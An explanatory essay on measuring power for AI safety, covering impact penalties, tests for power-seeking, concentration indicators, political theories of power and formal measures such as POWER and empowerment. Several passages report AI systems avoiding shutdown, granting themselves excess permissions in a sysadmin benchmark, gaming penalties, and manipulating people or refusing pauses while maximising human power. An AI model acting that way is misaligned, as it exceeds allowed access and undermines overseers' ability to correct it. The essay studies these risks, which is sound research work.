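# Choosing measures of power for AI safety: impact penalties, detection of power-seeking and indicators of power concentration

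## What is a power measure, and what do AI safety researchers want one for?

A power measure is a rule that assigns a number or a ranking to how much power an agent, a person or an organisation has in a given situation. Wealth statistics are a familiar, related kind of measure. For example, the Irish Examiner's *Just 0.001% hold three times the wealth of poorest half of humanity* reports a finding from the World Inequality Report 2026 that the richest tenth of the world's population own 75 percent of all wealth and the poorest half own 2 percent. Wealth is not the same as power, but it buys a good deal of it, so someone studying how power is distributed in a society might well start with wealth shares.

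Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm, want power measures for three purposes: to discourage an AI agent from gaining or disturbing power while it does its task, to find out whether a finished system tends to seek power, and to track how AI shifts power among people, companies, states and AI systems. Many of the available formal measures come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, so a few of its terms need defining first.

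### States, policies and values

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) explains several kinds of AI accident with a fictional office-cleaning robot. A similar example is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where the robot is, which doors are open and whether it carries a key. An *action* is something the robot can do in a state, such as moving to the next room. It leads to a new state, which sometimes depends partly on chance. A *policy* is a rule that fixes which action the robot takes in each state. A *reward function* assigns points to states or actions to express the task, such as 10 points for a clean kitchen and none for anything else. The *discount* is a factor, usually a little below one, that makes points count for less the later the robot earns them. With a discount of 0.9, 10 points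 count as 9 if they are one step away and as 8.1 if they are two steps away.

Suppose the robot is in the corridor and can get the kitchen clean in two steps. A policy that goes straight to the kitchen is worth 8.1, while one that goes by way of the charging dock takes four steps and is worth about 6.6. The *optimal value* of a state is what the best policy from that state is worth, so the corridor's optimal value is 8.1.

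A second reward function gives 10 points for watering the plants in the meeting room, which is locked. Without a key the robot cannot earn these points, so the optimal value is 0. If it is holding the key, it can water the plants in three steps, for an optimal value of about 7.3. The key doesn't change the optimal value for the kitchen task, but it raises the average over the two tasks from about 4 to 7.7.

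That average is already a crude power measure. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) describes power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and bases its measure, POWER, on an agent's average optimal value across many possible reward functions. Two other measures recur in this literature. *Empowerment* measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can influence later states. *Individual power*, from *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), adds up how reliably a person could attain each of many possible goals. All three, like that average, describe what someone could do, so a robot that holds the key keeps its score of 7.7 even if it never opens the meeting room.

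### Power-to and power-over

The key also shows an old distinction between *power-to* and *power-over*. *Power-to* is the ability to bring about outcomes, whether or not they concern other people. Thomas Hobbes described power in this sense, as a person's present means of getting some future good. *Power-over* is the ability to affect what other people do, can do or want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) credits the classic statement of power-over to the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability that someone can carry out their will despite resistance. According to the political scientist Robert Dahl, person A has power over person B insofar as A can make B act as B otherwise would not.

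A robot with a key to the meeting room gains power-to, because it can now reach the plants. If it holds the only key, it gains power-over as well, since the staff can meet there only when the robot opens the door. The average of 7.7 is the same in both cases. It depends on what the robot can reach and not on who else needs the room, so a researcher who worries about the locked-out staff has to compute something else, perhaps the staff's own ability to attain their goals. (Theorists disagree about whether power-over is just one kind of power-to, and the disagreement matters for what a measure ought to capture.)

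### Why power matters for safety

A robot does better at cleaning a kitchen, watering plants or sorting the post if its battery is full and nobody switches it off. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with so many final goals that agents with very different goals are likely to pursue them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a well-known formulation of the thesis in 2012. Turner and colleagues later proved a version of it, showing that in many environments where someone can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown and keep a range of options open.

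The theorem is about optimal policies and doesn't establish what a trained system will do. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats instrumental convergence as a conditional thesis and cites philosophical work on the opposite tendency, in which agents with different goals pursue different intermediate strategies. Researchers therefore have to test whether a particular system seeks power, and to do that they need some standard for what counts as power.

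People can also lose power without any agent seeking it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and states serve human interests partly because they depend on human work. If AI systems do the work more cheaply, firms come under pressure to hand over more and more decisions to them. A state funded by taxes on AI profits also has less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with power passing to AI systems themselves, but they note the better-known worry that AI will concentrate power in a small group of people. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, want a formal measure both to recognise an AI system that is amassing power and to track the power that humans retain.

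### Three uses, with a case of each

The first use is an *impact penalty*, a term subtracted from the agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent changes something, such as its own power. A computer calculates the penalty while the agent learns or acts. Amodei and colleagues observed that a designer may want a robot to do more than avoid damage. For example, it may be better if the robot never carries a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even when it has no plan to use the water there.

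Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, tried such a penalty in small grid worlds. In one, a crate stands between the agent and its goal, and an ordinary agent shoves the crate into a corner, where it stays for good. Turner's method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), gives the agent a set of *auxiliary rewards*, which are reward functions that it is not asked to pursue. At each step, the method calculates how much the action would change the agent's ability to earn them, compared with a *baseline* of doing nothing, and subtracts a multiple of that change from the reward. A crate stuck in a corner changes what the agent could achieve under many reward functions, so the shove incurs a large penalty and the agent reaches the goal without it. Five randomly generated auxiliary rewards were enough. Even in these toy worlds, the learning agent went through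 6,000 episodes of up to 20 steps each. No person could have scored every step, so a measure for this use has to be a formula that a machine can evaluate.

The second use is testing a finished system for power-seeking. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) gave language models routine jobs as administrators of a Linux computer. They defined the minimum resources and permissions each job required and counted anything beyond that as power-seeking. One job was to create an account for an auditor who was allowed only to read the log files. A model that did this but also gave itself unrestricted access to the machine would be flagged.

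Azarm and colleagues ran seven models through 2,800 tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, itself one of the seven, acted as judge and flagged 51 of the tasks, and human reviewers upheld 40 of the flags. After correction for the judge's errors, the rates for individual models ranged from 0 to 5.6 percent. The model with the highest rate often started on jobs that nobody had yet assigned to it, and Azarm and colleagues attributed some of its flags to hallucination rather than strategy. They wanted to measure *propensity*, meaning how inclined a system is to do something, rather than whether it is able to. POWER and related measures do not measure propensity. A *detector*, a test applied from outside to decide whether behaviour is power-seeking, has to be based on what the system does with its options and how much of that behaviour the task required.

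The third use is a *societal indicator*, a statistic meant to show how power is distributed. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. The figure is based on company disclosures and analysts' estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that it measures ownership rather than use. OpenAI and Anthropic rented most of the chips they ran on, so they account for very little of the measured ownership, even though most people would consider them major players.

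Measured concentration can depend heavily on what is counted. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) applies a standard index of market concentration, the sum of the squared shares of all actors, to business ties between companies. For computing and hardware, the result is equivalent to about 18 equally large actors. If five firms hold 71 percent of the chips, the same index applied to chip ownership gives the equivalent of at most about 10. Neither number is wrong, and neither is obviously the right measure of power. In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues instead propose combining many indicators into one index, which they restrict to power-over. They have developed the concept and leave the choice of indicators and weights to a later process with experts.

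### Reading a measure and optimising it

People read Epoch AI's percentage, form a view and perhaps act on it. Turner's penalty makes the measure part of what the agent optimises, because the learning process adjusts the agent's behaviour to maximise the reward minus the penalty.

This greatly affects how much error is tolerable in a measure. Suppose a measure scores 99 out of 100 plans correctly but gives the remaining plan, which is harmful, the best score. Someone who uses the measure to judge a randomly chosen plan will rarely be misled, but an agent that searches all 100 for the best score will pick the harmful one.

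*Goodhart's law* is the general pattern that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once someone or something optimises it. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot. In an ordinary office, the more bleach the robot uses, the more cleaning it has probably done. But if the robot is rewarded for using bleach, it can score just as well by pouring the bottle down the drain.

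Measures of power have the same problem. A designer might penalise an agent's empowerment to keep its influence small. Amodei and colleagues point out that the agent could then lower its score by smashing a vase, because this removes the option of breaking it later. Maximising a measure of human power, as Heitzig and Potham propose an AI system should do, can also go wrong. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) studies an objective of this type and lists among the possible results that the system manipulates people's beliefs and sometimes refuses to let them pause it. The paper leaves open whether this would be undesirable, since the system would do such things only where they increase aggregate human power. But the system would be increasing power as measured, so this defence depends on how well the measure captures actual human power.

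A measure can also shift from one use to the other. Azarm and colleagues' flag rate is used only for observation as long as nobody trains on it. It becomes a target once a developer adjusts a model until the flags disappear. Releasing whichever of ten candidate models scores lowest also makes it a target, though to a lesser degree. A statistic on chip ownership would similarly become a target if a law capped it, since a company could comply by leasing more of its chips and owning fewer.

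### One measure, several, or an ensemble

A single formal measure would be useful because a theorem proved about it would hold wherever researchers used it, and a test could check for exactly what a penalty was meant to prevent. But existing measures do not yet seem to be versions of one quantity. When Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared empowerment, individual power and a third quantity in simulated random environments, the scores were somewhat correlated but agreed on which state was best only about half the time. The three uses also differ in whose power matters, what data are available, and how much pressure there will be to game the measure.

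A third possibility is an *ensemble*, which combines several scores for the same case so that each may offset the others' errors. AUP already resembles one, since it uses many auxiliary rewards. Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016 that combining rewards, by averaging them or taking the lowest, might be harder to game than any single reward, but warned that some bad behaviour could still score well on all of them. Should research on power in AI safety aim at one measure, a separate measure for each use, or an ensemble?

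## Is there one correct definition of power for a measure to capture?

If power had one correct definition, researchers could judge every measure of power by how closely it matched that definition. Political theorists have disagreed about the definition for decades, and some think the disagreement can never end. Others think the theorists are using one word for several things, and still others think all the accounts share a simple underlying meaning. Which view is right affects how much researchers can expect from a single formal measure.

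### Essentially contested concepts

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that the proper use of some concepts "inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses". His examples were art, democracy, social justice and adherence to a religion. Two people can agree on every fact about a country's institutions and still disagree about whether it is a democracy, because one judges mainly by whether citizens can vote governments out and the other by whether they take part in political life at all levels. Gallie thought such disputes were genuine and that both sides could have respectable arguments, even though no argument would settle them.

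To explain how this is possible, Gallie imagined a bowling game without scores or judges. Each team concentrates on one aspect of play, such as speed or direction, and the champions are whichever team plays best. Each team's supporters sincerely believe that their team are the champions, and they keep trying to win over the other teams' supporters.

Gallie listed seven conditions for a contested concept of this kind. It must express approval of an achievement that has several parts, people must be able to rank those parts differently, and new circumstances must be able to change what counts as achieving it. Each side must know that others use the concept differently and must defend its own use against theirs. The last two conditions answer the objection that the fast bowlers and the straight bowlers may simply be playing different games, so that using two separate words would end the quarrel.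 Gallie replied that all the teams must take their style from the same admired model, such as an earlier team whose authority they all accept, and that their rivalry must plausibly help maintain that standard of play.

Power was not one of Gallie's examples, and it fits his conditions badly. We can call a dictator powerful without praising him. It is also hard to name a model case of power that all theorists accept and try to live up to. Without such a model, Gallie's reply to the objection fails, and theorists of power may indeed be using different concepts.

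### Lukes's three dimensions

The social theorist Steven Lukes nevertheless called power essentially contested in a 1974 book, which he expanded in 2005. He distinguished three views of power, each broader than the one before.

On the first view, power is visible when people openly disagree and one side wins. In a study of New Haven published in 1961, Robert Dahl examined whose preferences prevailed on key political issues. Different groups won on different issues, so Dahl concluded that the city had no ruling elite. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected a year later that powerful people can also control the agenda, for example by denying a group's grievances a hearing, so the issue never comes to a decision. Lukes added a third dimension, in which the powerful may shape what other people want, so no grievance arises.

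Suppose a factory fills a town with smoke. If the residents demand a clean-air rule and the council votes it down, a count of open conflicts records a win for the factory. If the council never discusses the demand, the count misses the factory's power, but a study of suppressed grievances would detect it. If the residents have learned to see smoke as a sign of prosperity, neither method detects it. To detect power in the last case, a researcher has to judge what the residents' real interests are, and people with different values will judge differently.

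Lukes also had a more radical reason for calling power contested. He argued that ideas about power can help to maintain a power structure or undermine it, so choosing a definition is partly a political act (2005 edition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

A formal measure can avoid some of this difficulty by averaging over all possible goals. The office robot's average does not depend on which task anyone has given it. A similar average for the residents would not depend on what they currently want, so residents who have given up on clean air would not score higher for being content. But for the same reason, the average cannot detect power of Lukes's third kind, because the residents' score would not fall if the factory manipulated their wishes while leaving their options alone.

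### Power or luck?

Lukes and Haglund (2005) argued in *Power and Luck* that no definition of power, however precise, can be free of values. Their test case was a definition by the political scientist Keith Dowding.

Dowding's definition builds on a distinction by the political philosopher Brian Barry. Barry defined *luck* as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and *decisiveness* as the increase in that probability if you try. Suppose a company wants a building permit. A friendly council would have an 80 percent chance of granting it if the company did nothing and a 90 percent chance if it lobbied, so the company's luck is 80 percent and its decisiveness is 10 percentage points. With a hostile council the chances might be 5 and 85 percent, so its luck would be 5 percent and its decisiveness 80 percentage points. According to Barry, an actor has more power the more opposition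 it can overcome. Dowding therefore defined power as the probability of getting what you want if you act, across all possible worlds that differ from the actual one only in what other people prefer.

POWER, Turner's measure, also averages over imagined preferences, but it varies only the agent's own and holds the rest of the world fixed, including other people's behaviour. Suppose the office robot has no key, but the staff will unlock the meeting room whenever it asks, which takes one extra step. The robot's average over its two tasks is then about 7.3, nearly as high as the 7.7 it would have with a key. An average in the spirit of Dowding's definition would also include offices where the staff refuse. If they refuse in half of the imagined cases, the score drops to about 5.7, while a robot with its own key stays at 7.7 as long as nobody takes the key away. This second average therefore also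 reflects how much the robot relies on other people's goodwill.

More controversially, Dowding applied the idea to capitalists. Electoral pressure and short time horizons keep governments from moving to a socialist economy, so capitalists often get what they want without doing anything. Dowding called this systematic luck and distinguished it from power. Lukes and Haglund objected that capitalists constrain politicians just by running their businesses, because a government's chances of re-election depend heavily on how businesses behave. They also argued that calling this advantage luck treats it as outside politics, even though countries with a social democratic history, such as those in Scandinavia, have made different political choices about income and welfare.

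Part of this disagreement is about facts, and Dowding offered a test for that part. Powerful capitalists will respond when someone challenges their interests, while those who are merely lucky will be unable to. But the test cannot settle whether an advantage that arrives without effort deserves as much attention as one that somebody fights for. People with opposed politics could calculate Dowding's probability, get the same number and still disagree about that. Lukes and Haglund seem right that leaving out effortless advantages is a choice with political consequences. The number could still be useful, though, and it need not depend on the politics of the person who calculates it.

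Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, distinguishes power from luck differently, by asking whether an outcome would come about if the agent favoured it. A mafia godfather whose henchmen guess his wishes and carry them out does nothing himself, yet it would be odd to call him lucky rather than powerful. He passes the test because, if he wanted something else, his henchmen would do that instead. A small country whose interests happen to coincide with those of a strong ally would fail the test if the ally ignored changes in those interests.

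### One word or many concepts?

The sociologist Mark Haugaard thinks Lukes was on the right track but should have accepted that there are many concepts of power. *Power: a "family resemblance" concept* (Haugaard 2010) draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's observation that board games, card games and ball games share no single feature that makes them all games, only overlapping similarities like those among members of a family. Haugaard's family of power concepts includes power-to, power-over, legitimate power and domination. He treats each concept as a tool that a theorist must show to be useful for the job. Confusion arises when someone carries the word "power" from one kind of discussion into another without noticing that its meaning has changed. Haugaard finds the worst confusion between sociologists, who analyse how power works, and political theorists, who ask when it is justified.

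Dowding is also a pluralist, but a stricter one. Dowding's *Why should we care about the definition of power?* argues that many definitions don't compete because they are useful in different contexts. Others do compete because they belong to theories that explain the same events differently, and then we should prefer the definition from the theory that explains those events better. For example, there are competing explanations of why workers fail to form a union. Dowding emphasises that groups are generally difficult to organise, which can defeat people even when nobody opposes them. Lukes and Haglund point out that American employers can sack organisers and face only mild penalties. If Lukes and Haglund are right, unions should be more common where the law protects organisers better, which researchers can check.

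Dowding also wants to keep values out of definitions as far as possible, so that people have their moral disagreements openly. Guzzini (2005), in *The concept of power: a constructivist analysis*, replies in effect that "power" has no neutral meaning, because its meaning always depends on a theory. This is a fair objection to defining power first and finding a theory later, but it is less of a problem for someone who states the theory along with the definition.

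Later, Dowding (2021), in *Power: ambiguous not vague*, argued that a single simple sense underlies all accounts of power. A vague word such as "tall" has no sharp boundary, but a researcher can set one, for example by counting everyone above 185 centimetres as tall. An ambiguous word such as "bank" has different meanings, which subscripts can keep apart, with bank₁ for the side of a river and bank₂ for the place that lends money. Dowding thinks "power" is ambiguous but, unlike "bank", keeps the same basic sense throughout, and people differ over what they apply it to.

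Several theorists have tried to state such a basic sense. *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* proposes that agents have power over an outcome to the extent that they can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. Abizadeh defines power as the capacity to obtain what one might want. Abizadeh's earlier article, *The Grammar of Social Power* (2021), describes two rival ways of unifying the concept. One treats all social power as power over others, and the other treats power over others as one kind of power to bring about outcomes. The second seems more promising for a measure that has to cover both a robot alone in a grid world and a government. But some theorists reject both and hold that "power to" and "power over" have fundamentally different meanings.

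### Does the dispute rule out a single formal measure?

Researchers can define a quantity and prove theorems about it even though the concept of power is contested. A theorem about POWER holds however political theorists define the word "power", just as a theorem about the mean of a list holds whether or not the mean is the best way to describe a typical income. But the dispute does mean that the theorem can't be treated as a result about power in every sense of the word. Researchers can respect this limit by saying which sense their measure uses.

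The best philosophical case for a single formalisation is that the different uses of "power" share one basic sense. If power is always somebody's ability to get some outcome if they wanted it, a general formula could express that idea and leave researchers to specify whose ability it is, which outcomes matter, how other people might react, and whether outcomes that arrive without effort count. Turner's measure and Dowding's definition could both be special cases of this formula.

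Such a formula would be useful because people would have to state choices that they now often leave unstated. They would still have to make those choices themselves, as the keyless robot's scores of 7.3 and 5.7 illustrate. The choice of outcomes matters just as much. Pratto (2016), writing for social psychologists, defines power as the possibility of meeting goals. This sounds very close to Turner and colleagues' description, but Pratto takes survival to be the fundamental goal of living things and well-being to be the standard. Someone who could attain a hundred minor goals but cannot get a necessary medicine might have a high average ability to attain goals and very little power by Pratto's standard. Deriving a measure from axioms would not remove the choice either, because somebody has to choose the axioms.

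Researchers could perhaps measure what they need without defining power. Pansardi attributes a similar view to Dowding, who argued that political scientists need no formal definition of power and reduced it to the resources that give people power. Pansardi defends both the concept and the practice of defining it. The philosopher Peter Morriss had earlier warned against equating power with its resources, a mistake known as the *vehicle fallacy*, and Dowding rejected the charge. For example, a key gives a robot access to a meeting room only while it fits the lock. If somebody changes the lock, the robot has the same resource but less power.

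Dowding's side has some merit. An ability that its owner has never used cannot be directly observed, but people can count keys, money and computer chips, so a resource count is often the only measure available. Still, a researcher needs an idea of power that is separate from the resource to know when the count misleads. For example, Epoch AI's ownership figures seem to understate the power of companies that rent their chips only because readers already think of power as something other than owning chips.

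### Choosing a definition by its purpose

Measurement theory offers a way to accept several definitions of power without accepting every measure. Specialists in psychological and educational testing usually ask whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation of a test's scores for a particular use, rather than whether the test is valid in general. A written exam on traffic rules may be valid for finding out who knows the rules but invalid for finding out who can drive safely at night, because the second use needs evidence that the exam doesn't supply.

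Social scientists who want to measure a broad, disputed concept usually start by narrowing it to one explicit definition. Then they choose indicators that fit the definition, collect data and check whether the scores behave as the definition implies. A researcher studying power in the AI industry might define it as "the ability to stop other organisations from training large models by refusing them computing capacity". Shares of chip ownership are a reasonable indicator of that, although the researcher should also look at rental contracts, since an owner who has promised its chips to a customer for five years cannot easily withdraw them. If the researcher instead defined power as "the ability to decide the behaviour of widely used AI systems", chip ownership would be a poor indicator, and it would be better to look at who trains the models and sets their rules.

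Starting with the available data and choosing a definition afterwards risks treating a number collected for the first definition as a measure of the second. This approach is tempting because the data on chips are relatively good.

Morriss argued that people need concepts of power for practical, moral and evaluative purposes, and Abizadeh uses the same division. For practical purposes, people want to know whom it would be useful to influence. For moral purposes, they want to assign responsibility and blame. For evaluative purposes, they want to judge a society by how it distributes power.

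The godfather's case shows why these purposes can call for different definitions. Someone judging how a town distributes power must count what the godfather gets without asking, or they will miss the worst inequality in town. But deciding whom to punish for a particular beating requires knowing whether he ordered it, and Abizadeh accepts that people may escape some kinds of sanction for outcomes they did not choose. Similarly, in AI safety, if officials anticipate what a large AI company wants and act on it unprompted, a societal indicator should include the company's advantage. There is less reason for a detector of power-seeking in a language model to count benefits the model gets without doing anything, because the detector is meant to measure what the model is inclined to do.

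A definition chosen for a purpose can still be a bad one, because once a researcher has stated the purpose, other people can show that the definition fails to serve it. The written exam is a bad test of night driving even if the examiners like it. Haugaard makes the same point about concepts when he denies that his pluralism is relativism. Dowding's requirement adds a further check, since definitions that support rival explanations have to be tested against the evidence. But a definition can serve its purpose well without the purpose being justified. A company that wants to look weak might define power as chip ownership, and the resulting measure might serve that purpose perfectly. Critics then have to object to the purpose, and Lukes's argument that definitions have political effects still applies.

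### Three ways to be disempowered

Arguments about AI risk often move from the claim that AI systems will gain power to the claim that humanity will lose it. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes three things the second claim could mean. *Domination* is illegitimate power over people. *Incapacitation* is the loss of people's ability to build a good life, including the ability to get food and shelter and to form social connections. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

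Bales shows that the argument from AI power to human disempowerment can rest on an ambiguity in the word "power". If power means dominating people, an AI system's gain is automatically a loss for them. But the usual argument that AI systems will seek power concerns power-to, the ability to achieve things, which one party can gain without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, may become rich and also enable other people to do more. The argument for disempowerment therefore needs further premises, such as that an AI system might take scarce resources that people need or use its abilities to control them. Bales also argues that the more radical losses are more plausible if AI systems have goals that cover large areas and long periods, since a system that only has to advise on a single share trade has little reason to run civilisation.

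Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, applies this analysis to the theorem by Turner and colleagues. In the theorem, an agent has more power when it is in a better position to achieve its goals, whatever they are. Thorstad points out that this definition matches none of Bales's three senses of power, and that an agent could seek this kind of power in order to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. The theorem alone therefore cannot show that AI systems will disempower people.

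Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't measure human disempowerment, but of the three senses of disempowerment, incapacitation is the closest to what it does measure. Incapacitation is a loss of power-to, so a measure of attainable goals could capture much of it if researchers applied the measure to people instead of the AI system and gave most weight to the goals that make up a decent life. Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power already applies to people, although someone would still have to choose the goals.

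Domination is harder to capture. Suppose the office robot holds the only key to the meeting room and lets the staff in whenever they ask. A measure that takes the robot's behaviour as given will show that the staff can attain almost everything they could before. Yet they depend on the robot's cooperation, and some philosophers would call this domination even if the robot never refuses. A measure that also includes what would happen if the robot's preferences changed, as Dowding's definition does, would reflect this dependence. It still wouldn't show whether the robot's control was legitimate. Bales mentions a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. The coach has much power over the players but does not disempower them, and a calculation of attainable goals would give the same result for a tyrant with the same options.

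Measuring each person's power separately can fail to detect disenfranchisement. If AI systems made every important decision about laws, investment and technology, but provided each person with a comfortable home, good health care and plenty to do, people could attain most of their everyday goals. Their total score would then be high, perhaps higher than today's. It would fall only if the list of goals included changing the direction of society. Even then, an individual's score might hardly change, because one voter in a large democracy has very little influence to lose. To detect the change, a researcher would have to treat citizens acting together as the agent and ask what they could still decide.

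## What do the main formal measures compute, and how far do they agree?

People who agree on whose power to measure, and for what purpose, still have to choose a formula. POWER, empowerment and individual power can give different results even for a pair of drinks machines.

Machine A has eight buttons that all deliver coffee, each in a cup of a different colour. Machine B has four buttons, for coffee, tea, soup and water, and uses only white cups. The user presses one button, so A leads to eight possible end states and B to four. Suppose the user may want any of the four drinks and doesn't care about cups. B then seems to give the user more power, since A is useless to them unless they want coffee.

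### POWER

The office robot's score of 7.7 was the average of its optimal values for two tasks. POWER is a more careful version of that average. Turner and colleagues subtract the reward for the state the agent is already in, because the agent has no control over it. They also rescale the result so that it doesn't grow without limit as the discount approaches one:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)] over reward functions R

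Here s is the state, γ (gamma) is the discount, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V(s) is the optimal value of s under the reward function R. To take the average, the researcher has to choose a probability distribution over reward functions.

With the drinks machines, the user keeps whatever end state they choose, so POWER simplifies to the reward of the best end state within reach, averaged over reward functions. If the researcher draws a separate reward for each end state, uniformly between 0 and 1, the best of n rewards is n/(n + 1) on average, so A has a POWER of 8/9 and B has 4/5. But if the researcher draws one reward per drink, all eight cups of coffee are worth the same, so A's POWER falls to 1/2 while B's is still 4/5.

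Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER depends on the distribution, so their theorems don't rely on any single one. They take a distribution, reassign its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting versions favour each state. At least as many versions favour A as favour B, because A has a copy of every option B has, plus four more. But the count includes many versions in which coffee is worth 0.9 in a red cup and 0.1 in a blue one, and it gives them as much weight as the versions that fit someone who cares only about the drink. Turner and colleagues note that some versions may be more likely than others in practice.

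*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) objects to this reliance on a distribution and argues that POWER confuses control with luck. A machine with a single coffee button would get the same score as A, 1/2, although its user decides nothing. If every drink were worth at least 0.9, that machine would score at least 0.9. In Brian Barry's terms, POWER adds together luck and decisiveness.

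A state with more POWER is not always one that most agents would head for. Turner and colleagues describe a fork where one road leads to three end states and the other leads more directly to two of the same three. With independent random rewards, the first road has more POWER (3/4 against 2/3). But it is the better choice only for the one-third of agents whose best end state is the one the second road doesn't reach. The other agents reach their best end state sooner by the second road.

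POWER also assumes that the agent finds the best policy. For anyone buying a lottery ticket, some policy picks the winning one, but it would be odd to say that the buyer has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore define a variant that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows about. On this variant, an agent's score can rise just because the agent learns more about its environment.

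### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, defined empowerment as the information-theoretic capacity of an agent's "actuation channel". A channel is anything that carries information from an input to an output. Here the input is what the agent does, and the output is what its sensors register later. For a single step, the formula is:

Emp(s) = the maximum of MI(A; S′) over all ways of choosing actions at random

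A is the agent's action and S′ is the state that follows. MI stands for mutual information, the average number of bits an observer learns about the action from seeing S′. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-two logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. Machine A therefore scores 3 bits, because 2³ = 8, and machine B scores 2.

Unlike POWER, empowerment doesn't count success due to luck. If B delivered a drink at random, its user would still get the drink they wanted a quarter of the time, but empowerment would be 0 bits because the drink wouldn't depend on which button they pressed.

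The formula uses a random choice of actions only to calculate the capacity. *Empowerment* (2013), a later introduction to the measure, stresses that even an agent driven by empowerment doesn't choose its actions that way. The calculation for B has the user press all four buttons equally often, but someone who wants tea presses the tea button every time.

Unlike POWER, empowerment needs no reward functions, but the researcher still has to decide which differences between states count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit by including a *sensor* that selects the parts of the future state the agent wants to control. If the sensor registers the drink but not the colour of the cup, A's eight end states become indistinguishable. A's empowerment then falls from 3 bits to 0, while B's remains at 2.

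To compute empowerment, the researcher also has to choose how many steps to look ahead. Turner and colleagues give an example of a state whose empowerment has one value when the number of steps is odd and another when it is even. They suggest that a version based on the agent's whole path might avoid such results. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use such a version, but they still have to fix the length of the path.

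### Individual power

Heitzig and Potham start from goals. In their framework a goal is a set of states, such as all the states in which the user has tea. For each goal g they define a *capability* C(s, g), which is the probability that a person in state s would attain g if they were pursuing it, discounted for the time this takes. The calculation works backwards from the end:

- If s already satisfies g, the capability is 1.
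- If everything is over and s does not satisfy g, the capability is 0.
- Otherwise, it is γ times the average capability in the next state.

The probabilities come from a model of how the person would behave, which can include mistakes and habits. Individual power then combines the capabilities for all the goals:

I(s) = log₂ of the sum of C(s, g)^ζ over all goals g

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than one and determines how much extra weight reliable attainment gets. If a person can bring about any one of k goals for certain, individual power is log₂ k whatever the value of ζ. With the four drinks as goals, and ignoring the discount, the capabilities for machine A are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their sum is 1, so individual power is 0 bits. For machine B all four capabilities are 1, which gives 2 bits. (Heitzig and Potham's own version would add a goal that the user's starting state already satisfies.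 Ruiz-Serra and colleagues leave such goals out, as here.)

Heitzig and Potham set out seven conditions that a measure of individual power should meet and proved that only a formula of this form meets them all.

The first four conditions are fairly mild. Power depends only on the capabilities, not on which goals they belong to. It rises continuously with each capability. A goal that is equally attainable in two states does not affect which state ranks higher. Adding an unattainable goal does not change power. Together, these conditions imply that power depends on a sum with one term per goal, where each term depends only on the capability for that goal.

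The fifth condition, a preference for reliability, requires power to rise when some capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. Each term must therefore grow at an increasing rate as the capability grows.

The sixth condition is that multiplying all capabilities by the same factor, as a delay does, must not change which of two states ranks higher. Only terms of the form C^ζ, where C is the capability, satisfy this, and the fifth condition requires ζ to be greater than one.

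The seventh condition is that power in unrelated situations adds. Suppose a snack machine, unrelated to machine B, offers two snacks. Together the machines offer eight combinations of a drink and a snack, so someone who can use both should have 2 + 1 = 3 bits. This condition means the measure must be logarithmic, and the choice of base two only sets the unit.

The proof is useful because it shows that critics of the formula must reject at least one of the conditions. The first and fifth seem the most open to challenge. The first rules out giving extra weight to the necessities that Pratto prioritizes. As for the fifth, suppose a person has a 50 percent chance of getting food if they try and a 50 percent chance of getting medicine. With ζ = 2, the sum is 0.5. If the chances change to 90 percent for food and 10 percent for medicine, the sum rises to 0.82. Anyone who needs both would probably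 call this change a loss of power.

The conditions do not fix the value of ζ. Heitzig and Potham propose ζ = 2, partly for reasons of symmetry. If exactly one of k goals comes about at random, whatever the person does, this value gives −log₂ k, the negative of the score for full control. A machine that delivered one of the four drinks at random would score −2 bits. The symmetry is elegant but is a weak reason to prefer 2 to 1.5.

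However, the formula does not remove luck completely. Suppose the user receives all four drinks whichever button they press. Each capability is 1, so individual power is 2 bits, even though the user has no influence. This can happen only when one end state satisfies several goals.

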